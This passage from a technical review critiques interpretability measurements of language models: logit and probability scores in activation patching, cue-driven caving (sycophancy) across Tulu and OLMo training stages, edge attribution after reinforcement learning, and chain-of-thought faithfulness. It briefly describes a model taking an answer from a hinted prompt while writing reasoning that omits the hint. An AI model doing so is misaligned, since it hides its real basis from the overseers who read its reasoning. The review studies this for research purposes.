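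The patch had almost no effect just after the list of options. Its effect rose sharply at the opening bracket right before the answer letter, where the recovered fraction went above 1. Wong and colleagues call this overshoot, because the patched run gives the right letter a higher logit than the clean run does. The right letter's lead over its rival can still be smaller than in the clean run. Suppose the right letter has a logit of 10 in the clean run, 4 in the corrupted run and 11 in the patched run, while its rival has 4, 10 and 9. The recovered fraction is then 1.17 for the right letter's logit but only 0.67 for the logit difference.

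The same ambiguity affects another of their tests on Llama. They moved the right answer's text to a different letter and patched the line breaks after the options, matching line breaks by letter. Changing only the probe's direction recovered 0.75 of the raw logit, while overwriting the whole vector recovered 0.18. They think the full vector clashes with the surrounding context, which is plausible. The logit difference would show whether this clash changed the model's choice or mainly lowered the logits of all the letters.

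Wong and colleagues also question the practice of patching mainly at the last token. Their probes could identify the winning option's position as soon as the last option ended, before the model reached the answer prompt. If the models they studied are typical, layer 24 in Olmo may be where the answer reaches the last token, and the model may have worked it out earlier. But the evidence for an early decision comes mostly from the probes, because patching the same signal at that earlier point barely affected the output.

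*Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* scores patches on MMLU questions by subtracting the mean logit of the four options from the logit of the right letter. It also checks whether the patch gives the right letter the highest logit. Raising only the right letter's logit by 1 increases the score by 0.75, and lowering one wrong letter's logit by 1 increases it by 0.25. A shift shared by all four letters doesn't change the score, which fixes the main weakness of raw logits. But the paper doesn't divide the score by the gap between the clean and corrupted runs, so a model with larger logits would still appear to have larger effects.

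The same paper uses probability to measure how personas affect answers. The average difference for negative student personas, such as a "bad student", was only −0.0027. An average that small could hide larger changes in logits on questions where the model was already nearly certain. For patching, the researchers kept only questions that one persona answered correctly and the other didn't. On many of these, the top answers probably had similar probabilities, which is where probability saturates least.

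*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (2026) patches activations in Qwen3-4B, Gemma-4-E4B-it and SmolLM3-3B on 512 science questions, in both directions. It scores each patch by the change in a decision margin and by whether the model asks for help, and compares the patch with a random change of the same size to the residual stream. This control helps separate the effect of the information in the patched activation from the effect of simply disturbing the model, which none of the scores can do reliably alone. The paper chose the layers on 128 separate questions before the test, so it couldn't pick layers that happened to give the largest effects on the test questions.

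## Following one circuit from base model to reinforcement learning

Wiegreffe and colleagues patched only the final version of Olmo. In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) followed a set of attention heads through the released stages of two training pipelines. Tulu 3 takes the base model Llama 3.1 8B through SFT, DPO and RLVR, and OLMo 2 has similar stages at 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters.

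The experiments tested how models respond to misleading cues in multiple-choice questions. A cue points to a wrong option without giving evidence for it, as when the user adds "I think the answer is B." The other three cue types were a fake earlier answer attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example that gives the same question a wrong label. A model caves if it answers correctly without the cue but picks the cued option with it.

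### Three scores from the option letters

Gupta and colleagues read the logits of the option letters at the last token of the prompt. A letter can be a token with or without a leading space, so they combine the two:

s_B = log(exp z("B") + exp z(" B")).

A softmax over these letter scores gives each option a probability within the candidate set. They then compute three scores, using T for the right option and X for the cued wrong one.

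Among questions the model answers correctly without the cue, the caving rate is the share on which it switches to X with the cue. Susceptibility is p(X) with the cue minus p(X) without it, so it also captures shifts too small to change the answer. Recovery is the fraction of caved answers that return to T when patching replaces a head's output at the last token of the cued prompt with its output on the uncued prompt.

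Caving and recovery depend only on which letter ranks first. Sharpening the distribution by multiplying every logit by the same number greater than 1 doesn't change that, except in rare cases where a letter's two tokens split its probability. Susceptibility is a difference of probabilities, so the same multiplication can raise or lower it.

Recovery is also hard to compare across training stages, because it can fall when the cue becomes stronger, even if the patched heads do exactly what they did before. If a cue puts X ahead of T by 1 nat, a patch that removes 2 nats from that lead restores the right answer. If further training widens the lead to 3 nats, a patch that still removes 2 nats leaves X ahead and counts as a failure.

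### Eight heads and where they came from

To find the heads, Gupta and colleagues patched each head in a band of middle layers and ranked them by recovery. They then patched the top eight together on a second set of caved answers, though about a fifth of Llama's answers in this set had also been used for the ranking. Patching the eight heads reversed 92% of the answers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 85% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 69% in Gemma 2 9B, while patching random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the effect was spread across more heads, and patching the top eight reversed only 44%.

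These heads don't seem to specialize in separate cue types. When the researchers ranked heads on three cue types and patched them on the fourth, recovery was between 60% and 98% in the two models they tested.

They sorted the heads into readers and writers. A reader's strongest attention from the last token usually falls on the cued option's letter. A writer's strongest attention is usually elsewhere, but patching it reverses many caved answers. They copied the base model's query and output weights for three readers and three writers into the SFT version of Tulu 3. Caving barely changed, from 0.80 to between 0.81 and 0.82. Tuning therefore doesn't seem to have built cue-following into those weights, though the copied heads still received their input from tuned layers.

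Fine-tuning the Llama base model on 200 ordinary assistant examples without cues was enough to make the heads affect its answers in a chat. The resulting models picked the cued option on 86% to 94% of a fixed set of prompts, compared with 80% for the full SFT model. These percentages don't describe typical questions, because the researchers chose prompts on which another tuned model had caved. Patching the eight heads from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct reversed 54% to 73% of the new models' caved answers.

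### Prompt format as a confound

If the heads exist before tuning, base models should also give in to the cue, but in the usual comparison they hardly do. Gupta and colleagues tested six base models and their tuned versions in both the chat template and plain text. They compared each pair only on questions that both versions answered correctly without the cue.

| Model | Chat: base | Chat: tuned | Chat: questions | Plain text: base | Plain text: tuned | Plain text: questions |
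|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.00 | 0.62 | 37 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 93 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.02 | 0.37 | 51 | 0.71 | 0.25 | 207 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.00 | 0.48 | 40 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 173 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.19 | 0.77 | 31 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 142 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.46 | 0.15 | 207 | 0.51 | 0.19 | 254 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.20 | 0.15 | 88 | 0.25 | 0.08 | 294 |

With the chat template, tuning appears to make the first four models much more likely to cave. In plain text, the tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B are less likely to cave than the base versions, and the difference in Gemma 2 2B is no longer significant. Only OLMo 2 still shows an increase, which is not significant when the researchers score the generated answers.

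The first four base models answered only 11% to 16% of uncued questions correctly in the chat template. Matching questions removes differences in knowledge, since a model can't abandon an answer it never gave, but it doesn't correct for a prompt format that one of the models can't handle. A base model that gave the same letter to every question would get a few right by chance and never abandon those answers. Its results would look much like those of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B in the chat columns.

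Plain text also affects the model's behavior. The tuned OLMo 2 model caved on 43% of its matched questions in plain text and 77% in chat, although the two sets of questions differ. Plain text is better for studying what tuning changed inside these models, because both the base and tuned versions can do the task in that format. The tuned model's chat results are a better guide to what users will see.

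The chat template also affects confidence. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked models 22,267 factual questions and counted wrong answers with an average token probability of at least 0.95. The Llama 3 8B base model gave 18 such answers, and the tuned model gave 637 with its chat template and 108 without it. Removing the template leaves only 15% of the increase in Llama 3 8B, 34% in Qwen3-8B and 51% in Mistral 7B, so the counts don't support the paper's claim that most of the increase comes from the changed weights. These percentages are only a rough measure of the weights' effect, because the base models also had solved examples in their prompts.

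### Letter scores and generated answers

Candidate-set probability does not measure how likely the model is to reply with a letter at all, so it can be a poor predictor of the model's actual answer.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option with the highest first-token probability with the option chosen in the written reply, across six tuned models. On MMLU, the two differed on 9% of questions for Mixtral 8x7B and 51% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Llama's accuracy was 41.0% by its written answers and 34.9% by its first tokens, and its mismatch rate reached 66% on a set of opinion questions. Some replies began with a phrase such as "Sure", and others were refusals. Even a first token that matches an option letter can mislead. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) gives the example "A possible answer could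 be C", where "A" is an article.

*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more extreme case. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer with a letter, and then asked how many of 100 readers would get it right. The allowed forecasts were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. Qwen3 models usually began by answering the quoted question, and in one example the five forecasts together had a probability of about 5 × 10⁻¹². Renormalising over the five still produced a forecast, but averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts predicted readers' success no better than chance, with an AUC of 0.493. Adding the start of a reply, "Out of 100 such readers, about", raised the AUC to 0.615.

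Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the allowed answers before renormalising, and treat a median total below 0.5 as a warning. A low total doesn't always make the score useless. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" typically had a combined probability below 10⁻⁷, but their renormalised probabilities still separated right from wrong trivia answers with an AUROC of 0.86.

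Gupta and colleagues checked their letter scores against the answers the models generated. The scores matched the answers on 94% to 100% of prompts in five instruct models and in the 7B to 13B checkpoints from the training pipelines. For base models in plain text, agreement was only 60% to 93% on the questions used to compare formats. Gemma 2 2B, for example, often began its answer with a newline.

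The base models are less reliable here, whereas Wang, Ma and colleagues found serious mismatches in tuned models. Reliability seems to depend on whether the model begins its answer at the position being scored, and the same prompt can lead one version of a model to do this but not another. In this study the plain-text comparisons kept their direction when the researchers scored generated answers instead, so the mismatch doesn't overturn the result.

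### Which tokens count as a letter

Some tokenizers have a single token for an opening bracket and a letter, such as "(B", and the original letter scores left these tokens out. Including them changed the chosen letter on at most 5% of the prompts checked in the tuned models. But Tulu's rise in susceptibility between DPO and RLVR shrank from 0.047 to 0.036 on the four main cue types and from 0.071 to 0.049 on two held-out cue types, though both rises remained significant.

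Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.3 as "A" and 0.3 as "(A", and gives the cued answer 0.3 as "B" and 0.1 as "(B". The cued answer's candidate-set probability is 0.50 without the fused tokens and 0.40 with them. If training or the cue changes how often the model starts with a bracket, leaving out these tokens can make its preference appear to change.

The choice of token can also distort a comparison of calibration. *Mind the Gap* (2025) scored MMLU answers using either the bare letter or the letter with its leading space. With the bare letter, the expected calibration error of Llama 3.1 8B was 2.58% for the base version and 4.19% for the instruct version, so tuning appears to make the error 1.6 times as large. With the space, the errors were 0.50% and 3.77%, and the increase appears to be 7.5 times. Combining both tokens, as Gupta and colleagues do, avoids this choice.

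### From DPO to reinforcement learning

Comparing the DPO and final RL checkpoints avoids most of these format problems, because both use the same chat template (apart from one extra token at the start in OLMo 2 32B) and both normally begin their answers with a letter. The table shows the change in susceptibility on questions that both checkpoints answered correctly without the cue.

| Pipeline | Milder suggestions | Four main cue types | Held-out cue types | Arithmetic |
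|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | +0.075 | +0.050 | +0.071 | +0.045 |
| OLMo 2 7B | +0.074 | +0.053 | +0.036 | +0.116 |
| OLMo 2 13B | +0.015 | +0.009 | – | – |
| OLMo 2 32B | +0.031 | +0.036 | – | – |
| Tulu 3 70B | −0.001 | – | – | – |

Susceptibility rose in 12 of the 13 tests, and 11 of those increases remained significant after correction for multiple testing. The exception, Tulu 3 70B, is weak evidence about larger models, because its RL stage changed the weights 45 times less than the 8B model's RL stage did.

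Gupta and colleagues had planned to use stronger cues but replaced them with milder suggestions because of saturation. At two of the three strongest wordings, both checkpoints switched to the suggested answer on 98% to 100% of questions. Replacing the cues was a reasonable fix. Measuring how far X led T in logits would also have been reasonable, since that lead can keep growing after every answer has switched.

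The same ceiling may affect comparisons between cue types. In Tulu 3 8B, susceptibility rose by 0.132 for a wrong worked example but only 0.009 for the standard suggested answer. RL might have increased the worked example's effect much more, or the suggested answer might already have been near its maximum effect. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* describes the general problem in psychology, where an interaction between two factors on the probability scale can disappear after a transformation such as the logit.

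To find where the change happens, the researchers swapped attention patterns between the DPO and RL checkpoints of Tulu 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They recorded where each checkpoint's heads attended on a prompt. They then ran the other checkpoint on the same prompt with those patterns in six middle layers, just below the first reader head. The rest of the computation used the receiving model's own weights. The score is

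M = (susceptibility after the swap − the model's own susceptibility) / (the other model's susceptibility − the model's own susceptibility).

M is a recovered fraction, with the two checkpoints in place of the clean and corrupted runs. For suggested answers, M was 0.72 and 0.73 in the two swap directions for Tulu, and 0.61 and 0.62 for OLMo, so the swap moved each checkpoint most of the way to the other's level.

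In the first control swaps, random sets of Tulu layers that happened to include layer 17, which contains the main writer head, gave values of 0.63 to 0.74 and broke a rule the researchers had set in advance. They then drew 20 new random sets for each pipeline that avoided the middle layers and the known reader and writer layers, and every result was below 0.3 in absolute value. Swapping layer 17 alone gave 0.68 and 0.64, and swapping it with the six middle layers gave 0.88 and 0.89. The effects overlap, so M doesn't measure the six layers' separate share of the change.

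### How much of the rise could be sharpening

The output distribution does sharpen somewhat between these Tulu checkpoints. Huang and colleagues found that from DPO to RLVR, first-token entropy fell from 2.150 to 1.936 nats and the gap between the top two logits rose from 1.776 to 2.024, a factor of 1.14. But they measured these over the whole vocabulary, on open factual questions. Some of the drop in entropy could come from probability moving between tokens that a softmax over option letters ignores, so the distribution over letters might have sharpened by more or less than this.

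When the cue raises the logit of X above that of T, multiplying the logits usually increases susceptibility, because it pushes p(X) further above 0.5. When the cue brings X's logit close to T's but not above it, the same multiplication usually lowers susceptibility. The average effect therefore depends on how many questions fall into each case.

Rescaling by a factor of 1.14 can raise susceptibility on a question by at most 0.06 if T and X are the only letters that matter. It reaches that limit only when X trails T by about 1.4 nats without the cue and leads by about 1.4 nats with it. With four letters the limit is about 0.08, again only in the most favourable case. Rescaling of this size is therefore very unlikely to explain all of Tulu's average rise of 0.075 on the milder suggestions, though a larger factor for the option letters could.

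The caving rate is better evidence of a change beyond rescaling, because rescaling can't change which letter ranks first. OLMo 2 7B's caving rate rose by 5.7 percentage points from DPO to RL on part of the milder set. When Tulu 3 8B answered without reasoning, its caving rate rose from 88% to 96% on knowledge questions and from 79% to 90% on arithmetic, although the two checkpoints may not have been scored on exactly the same questions. Both pipelines seem to have changed something other than a common scale.

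The attention swap also suggests that RL did more than scale the final logits. If RL had only multiplied the logits at the last step, the two checkpoints would have had identical attention patterns, and swapping them would have had no effect. The swap shows that much of the change passes through the middle layers, but it doesn't separate a stronger response to cues from a general gain in certainty. Different attention in those layers could make a model more certain of every answer, whether or not the prompt contains a cue.

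Gupta and colleagues also found no reliable change in confidence on uncued questions. They measured confidence as the probability of T minus that of the most likely other option, a score that saturates. The next table uses invented numbers for one question with two options to show three different changes in the logits that each raise susceptibility by about 0.075.

| Change after DPO | Lead of T without the cue | Shift towards X from the cue | Lead of X with the cue | Susceptibility | Confidence without the cue |
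|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.00 | 5.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| All logits × 1.34 | 5.36 | 6.70 | 1.34 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Stronger cue | 4.00 | 5.42 | 1.42 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| Weaker preference for T | 3.50 | 5.00 | 1.50 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Confidence differs between the three cases, but only by a few hundredths. If T starts with a lead of 6 nats, losing half a nat lowers confidence by only 0.003. Selecting questions that both checkpoints answer correctly makes such large leads more common. The null result is therefore weak evidence against either sharpening or a weaker preference for the right answer.

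A log-odds reanalysis would measure the lead and the shift directly. De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026) did this for base and tuned models in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*. They took two-option questions on which both models initially favoured the right answer, and calculated that answer's log-odds against the wrong one, with and without social pressure.

Across 23 pairs of models, tuning raised the median initial lead of the right answer by 10.75 nats. Pressure shifted the tuned models 2.67 nats further towards the wrong answer than the base models, but the tuned models' initial leads were also 3.9 times as spread out. When De Marez and colleagues divided each shift by its model's spread, the difference between base and tuned models was no longer distinguishable from zero, so the larger raw shift does not by itself show that tuned models are more susceptible.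 The tuned models gave in to the pressure less often, on 16.3% of the paired cases against 23.3% for the base models.

Dividing by the spread assumes that a wider spread reflects only a larger scale. But tuning could also widen the spread by making the model more certain on easy questions without changing its certainty on hard ones. De Marez and colleagues didn't analyse the DPO and RL stages separately, so we can't tell from their result what happened in Tulu and OLMo.

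A more direct test would plot T's lead over X in the RL checkpoint against its lead in the DPO checkpoint, with one point per prompt, cued or uncued. If RL only multiplied the logits, all the points would lie on one line through the origin. If it also strengthened the cue, the cued points would fall below the line through the uncued points. A constant loss of preference for T would shift both sets of points down by the same amount. The letter scores should include the fused tokens, which account for up to a third of the measured rise in Tulu.

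The attention swap needs the same test on uncued prompts. Gupta and colleagues checked that the models still answered these correctly after the swap, but a change in scale wouldn't alter the answers. If the swap multiplied T's lead by the same factor with and without the cue, the middle layers would be carrying a general change in certainty. If it changed only the shift produced by the cue and not the uncued lead, that would be much stronger evidence that RL made the model more responsive to cues.

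## Edge attribution before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics

Gupta and colleagues could score a model on one answer letter, but no single token in a long mathematical solution captures the reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025) therefore scored each model on stretches of its own solutions. They applied edge attribution patching (EAP) to four pairs of models with about 7 billion parameters and concluded that online reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from answers it generates during training, strengthens the network's internal connections and makes their activity more varied.

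Two of the four model pairs used GRPO to train the later model (DeepSeek-Math and a Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1), one used PPO (Mistral) and one used DPO (Qwen2.5). All the earlier models had gone through supervised fine-tuning, so the study compares stages of tuning and includes no base model. The questions came from GSM8K (school word problems), MATH (competition problems) and College Math.

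### From solved problems to edge scores

1. Both models in a pair answer the questions, and the researchers keep those that both get right.
2. They drop questions with unusually short or long answers (below half or above 1.5 times the pair's average length) and those where the two answers differ too much in length. One answer can still be up to 1.67 times as long as the other.
3. They cut every answer to its first T tokens, where T is 3%, 10%, 30% or 50% of the average length.
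4. They compute each model's cross-entropy on its own shortened answer, L = −(1/T) Σ log p(s_t), where s_t is the token the model generated at position t.
5. A backward pass gives the gradient of L with respect to H, the hidden state that an attention or MLP block reads. If an earlier block contributes the vector O to H, the score of that edge is −⟨∇_H L, O⟩, an estimate of how much the loss would rise if O were missing.

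They did this for 100 pairs of answers per dataset and length.

Each score is measured against an edge that carries nothing, rather than against a corrupted prompt. It therefore covers everything the edge contributes to the text, including grammar, notation and arithmetic. The linear estimate is unreliable for a change as large as removing a whole block's output, so it is safer to read the scores as local sensitivities than as the effects of deleting edges.

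Zhang and colleagues summarise the scores in three ways. One of these, activation intensity, is the average absolute score over all edges and answers. It depends on the gradient as well as the activation, so it can rise when no activation has changed.

Information complexity is the entropy of a histogram of the absolute edge scores, −Σ p_b log p_b, where p_b is the share of scores in bin b. It measures how spread out these scores are and is unrelated to the entropy of the model's output.

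Kurtosis measures how far a few extreme edges stand out from the rest. For each answer, one averages the fourth power of the scores' deviations from their mean, divides by the squared variance and subtracts 3. A normal distribution gives 0. Multiplying every score by the same number leaves kurtosis unchanged.

### Stronger and more even scores, with exceptions

The table shows the results on MATH at the longest cut-off available for each pair. Longer texts from the two Qwen pairs didn't fit into GPU memory.

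| Pair | Training | Share of average length | Intensity (×10⁻⁴) | Complexity | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math | GRPO | 50% | 5.64 → 6.02 | 0.271 → 0.293 | 303 → 189 |
| Mistral | PPO | 50% | 3.58 → 4.05 | 0.045 → 0.322 | 285 → 220 |
| Distilled Qwen | GRPO | 10% | 4.51 → 5.59 | 0.111 → 0.196 | 1,270 → 920 |
| Qwen2.5 | DPO | 30% | 4.39 → 4.21 | 0.110 → 0.134 | 849 → 761 |

Across all datasets and lengths, intensity rose in 26 of the 30 comparisons for the three online pairs. All four exceptions were in DeepSeek-Math, three of them on College Math. At the 50% cut-off, the rises for DeepSeek-Math and Mistral ranged from 2% to 20%. Mistral also had exceptions at the 3% cut-off, where complexity fell and kurtosis rose on both MATH and GSM8K.

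Under DPO, intensity never changed by more than 5%, and it fell in seven of 11 comparisons. The other two measures don't distinguish DPO from online training nearly as well. Kurtosis fell in all seven DPO comparisons on MATH and GSM8K. Complexity rose at every length on GSM8K but fell in two of three comparisons on MATH.

Mistral's scores remained highly concentrated despite the large jump in complexity. An entropy of 0.045 means that at least 99% of the scores lay in a single bin, and at 0.322 at least 90% still did. If the bins run from zero to the largest score, one extreme edge can leave nearly all the others in the lowest bin. A fall in that one score would then look like greater diversity throughout the network.

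### The case for online learning

Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference between the methods to the source of the training answers. PPO and GRPO keep sampling new answers from the model as it changes, so reward can reinforce paths through the network that a fixed dataset would never activate. In their account, DPO is more like supervised fine-tuning because it learns from pairs sampled once from the initial SFT model.

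The explanation is plausible, but this DPO model is an awkward test of it. Zhang and colleagues say elsewhere that it was trained with iterative DPO, which normally collects fresh answers between rounds. Its starting model and training data also differ from those of the other three pairs. Shi, Han and colleagues compared RL with SFT more cleanly in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, training both from one base model on identical data. Adding a DPO model to such a comparison would show whether the training method makes the difference.

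Higher intensity also doesn't seem necessary for better performance in mathematics. DPO raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on MATH from 75.7% to 82.6%, while PPO raised Mistral's from 29.1% to 32.6%.

To test whether the internal changes cause the improvement, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on GSM8K with a variant of GRPO, sampling the training answers at temperature 0.6 or 1.0. The run at 0.6 reached 51.2% accuracy, while the run at 1.0 stalled at around 36.5%. In the middle of training, intensity and complexity also peaked higher in the 0.6 run, and kurtosis fell further.

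They take this as support for a causal role. The result shows that the three measures change when training succeeds, but a by-product of successful training would also change, and sharper outputs might too. The temperature changed which answers the model learned from, but it didn't control for how certain the model was when they scored the edges. The study reports no output entropies for any of its models.

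### How certainty affects the loss gradient

As derived earlier, the gradient of a token's log-probability contains a factor, 1 − p, that approaches zero as the model becomes certain of that token. If reinforcement learning had only made the models more certain, with every edge still moving the logits by the same amount, intensity should have fallen. It rose, so smaller gradients can't explain the change and may even have hidden part of the increase.

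Separate evidence suggests that the output sharpened in one of the four pairs. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, measured the same distilled Qwen model and its GRPO-trained successor, AceReason-Nemotron-7B. Average entropy per token fell from 0.35 to 0.27 nats on 500 MATH problems, and from 0.37 to 0.23 over five benchmarks. They averaged over whole answers, whereas the intensity figures for this pair cover at most the first 10%, so the match is imperfect. We also can't assume that the other pairs sharpened, because token entropy rose in two other RL-trained models in their study.

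But sharpening can raise intensity if it comes from larger logits. Multiplying all the logits by 1.5 also multiplies every edge's effect on them by 1.5, and for an uncertain token this outweighs the shrinking gradient. The next table uses invented numbers for a choice between two tokens. Removing the edge would shift the log-odds by 1 nat before the rescaling and 1.5 nats after it. The typical score is the root mean square over tokens sampled from the model, which equals the shift times √(p(1 − p)).

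| Position | Probability of likelier token | Typical score before | Typical score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 0.70 → 0.78 | 0.458 | 0.620 |
| Nearly certain | 0.990 → 0.999 | 0.099 | 0.048 |

In a text with one uncertain position for every four nearly certain ones, average entropy falls by a third, but the typical edge score for the whole text rises by 26%. The largest rise in intensity in the MATH results above is 24%, so rescaling alone could produce an increase of that size without changing what any edge does. Whether it did so in these models depends on how their uncertainty was distributed over tokens, which can't be determined from average entropy.

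Real solutions are at least as uneven as this example. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) measured the entropy of over a million tokens in Qwen3-8B's reasoning on competition problems. About half were below 0.01 nats, and a fifth were above 0.672. If these were all two-way choices, an edge with the same effect on the log-odds would typically score over 13 times as much at 0.672 nats as at 0.01. The uncertain tokens were often connectives such as "however" and "thus", while word endings and pieces of formulas were usually predictable. Intensity may therefore reflect how a model chooses its next step much more than how it carries out a calculation.

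Reinforcement learning can change those few tokens in particular. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* found that in a Qwen3-14B model trained with RLVR, the tokens with the highest initial entropy tended to gain the most entropy. A model could thus become more certain at most tokens and still have a larger loss gradient.

Near-certain tokens cause a different problem. At the 3% cut-off, Mistral's intensity on MATH was only 9.5 × 10⁻⁷ before PPO, about 700 times lower than at the 10% cut-off, most likely because the model gave its opening words probabilities close to 1. After PPO the intensity was 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, nearly four times as high, but a rise in 1 − p from one in a million to four in a million, too small for a reader of the answers to notice, would be enough to cause that increase.

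### Scoring a model on its own text

Using a model's own output as the target has a less obvious consequence. Suppose that removing an edge would change the logit of token i at some position by δ_i. To first order, the loss on the generated token s changes by

Σ p_i δ_i − δ_s.

If the model sampled s at temperature 1, this averages to exactly zero over the tokens it could have sampled, because the average of δ_s is Σ p_i δ_i. An edge's score is then positive for some generated tokens and negative for others, and these scores largely cancel in a long text. The remainder is typically about √(Var_P(δ)/T), with the variance averaged over positions. The same variance determines the KL divergence caused by a small patch.

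The published figures follow much the same pattern. The longest cut-off is 16.7 times the shortest, so cancellation predicts an intensity about 4.1 times lower. In DeepSeek-Math and Qwen2.5, the measured intensity was 3.2 to 5.3 times lower. Falling entropy later in the answers could account for some of the decline. The published settings also omit the sampling temperature, and at a low temperature the scores wouldn't average to zero. Still, an edge that consistently helped to predict the text shouldn't lose most of its score in a longer sample.

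Intensity would then mainly measure how strongly an edge can shift the model between continuations to which it already assigns substantial probability. This is reasonable to measure, but an edge can score highly without making the right answer more likely.

Each model also wrote the text on which it was scored. Matching the solutions' lengths doesn't control for their wording, so one solution may consist mostly of equations and the other of explanations, with different numbers of uncertain tokens. A change in style after reinforcement learning could raise intensity even if both models would process any given text identically.

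A block's edge scores can also grow if training enlarges its output relative to the other blocks' outputs and the embedding. Multiplying the embedding and every block's output by the same number would not change the scores, because the normalisation before each block makes the gradients smaller by the same factor. Growth in one block's relative output would be a real change inside the model, but a different one from more connections coming into use. Reporting activation and gradient norms separately would help to distinguish the two.

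Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, object that the three measures show the size and spread of the attributions, but not which components the gain in reward depends on. Their evidence only partly supports this, because they compare their own measure of control with the length of each component's output vector, whereas EAP scores include a gradient and so give some information about influence.

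Tan and colleagues' measure is useful for a different reason. It scores the same verified correct answer as the model changes, and divides the gradient of the answer's log-probability by the log-probability itself. When a token's probability p is close to 1, both quantities are proportional to 1 − p, so this vanishing factor cancels. In a longer answer, the uncertain tokens still dominate both quantities.

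### Separating changed circuitry from changed confidence

Researchers could resolve most of these ambiguities without training another model. They could start by scoring both models on both sets of answers. If intensity depends mainly on which model wrote the text, the reported rise largely reflects a difference in style. Using both sets would also reveal the bias in a comparison that uses only one model's answers. The other model is then scored on some tokens it would not have generated, which can raise its loss gradient.

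Replacing the loss with log-odds would remove the vanishing factor. The gradient of log-odds equals the gradient of log-probability divided by 1 − p, so the only change needed is to weight each token's term by 1/(1 − p) before the usual backward pass. However, the many trivial tokens would then count as much as the interesting ones, and rounding would become a problem when p is very close to 1. Log-odds also grow when the logits do. Dividing each edge's score by the total over all edges would cancel a common scale, but it would also discard any real increase shared by the whole network.

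The study averages the loss per token, but the researchers take absolute values only after combining the tokens, so positive and negative contributions can cancel. Scoring each token separately and taking the absolute value of each score before combining them would prevent this. It would also allow comparisons between tokens on which the two models are about equally uncertain. This needs many more backward passes, so it would have to be limited to a sample of positions.

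A temperature test would take less compute. One would raise the later model's temperature until its average entropy on a shared text matched the earlier model's, then recompute the scores. The difference in intensity would disappear if reinforcement learning had only multiplied the logits by a constant. Any remaining difference would mean that something else had changed, though not necessarily the circuit for mathematics.

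The published averages have no error bars, so it is also unclear how much intensity varies between two samples of answers from one model. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo show how comparing a model with itself can serve as a control. They trained crosscoders, which learn a shared set of features from the activations of two models, on Qwen3-4B and a version of it tuned with GRPO on mathematics. Some features were specific to one model and reappeared when training started from a different random seed. When the crosscoders instead received two identical sets of activations from the same model, none of the 12 found any such features.

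The reproducible features nevertheless failed a causal test in which Fujisawa and Kondo compared removing them with a random control of matched magnitude. Researchers could run the same test on the edges that strengthen most after reinforcement learning. If those edges are responsible for the improvement, removing them should reduce the later model's gain in accuracy more than removing random edges with equally large scores.

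## KL divergence after reinforcement learning has made answers nearly certain

Zhang and colleagues didn't report how certain their models were when they scored the edges. In *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, Jia, Benton and Easley (2026) compared their own scores with the entropy of the answer. In a model trained with reinforcement learning to repair code, KL divergence varied so strongly with entropy that they used gradients as their main measure instead.

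They study the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Developers read this reasoning to catch unwanted behaviour, which works only if the answer really comes from it. A model could also take its answer straight from a hint in the prompt and write reasoning that never mentions the hint. (The paper also proposes training methods that discourage this.)

### Two masks and two kinds of score

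Information in the prompt can reach the answer by two routes. The positions that produce the answer can attend to the prompt directly, or they can attend to the reasoning, which the model generated while attending to the prompt. Jia and colleagues block one route at a time by setting the relevant attention logits to −∞, which makes the attention weights 0. A language model predicts each token from the position before it, so the mask must include the position that predicts the first answer token.

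With P for the prompt, C for the chain of thought and A for the answer, the two KL scores are

KL-DE = KL(p(A|P,C) ‖ p(A|C)) and KL-Nec = KL(p(A|P,C) ‖ p(A|P)).

KL-DE (direct effect) is high when blocking the prompt changes the answer distribution a lot, and KL-Nec (necessity) is high when blocking the reasoning changes it a lot.

Under the mask, p(A|C) can still depend on the prompt, because the internal vectors of the reasoning tokens stay in place and can carry information from the prompt that the written words leave out. In *CASE*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared the same mask with deleting the prompt, using a Llama-3.1-8B model they had fine-tuned. On a set of easy science questions, replacing the reasoning with dots changed 63.6% of answers under the mask and 37.4% after deletion, so the two methods aren't interchangeable.

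The gradient scores use the unmasked run. Let g_t be the length of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the embedding (input vector) of token t. Then

Grad-DE = Σ_P g_t / Σ_all g_t and Grad-Nec = Σ_C g_t / Σ_all g_t,

where the sums run over the prompt, the reasoning or all the tokens. A fifth score is the entropy of the answer when a separate reference model sees only the reasoning. It is low when the reasoning is enough to determine the answer.

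### The test on hinted questions

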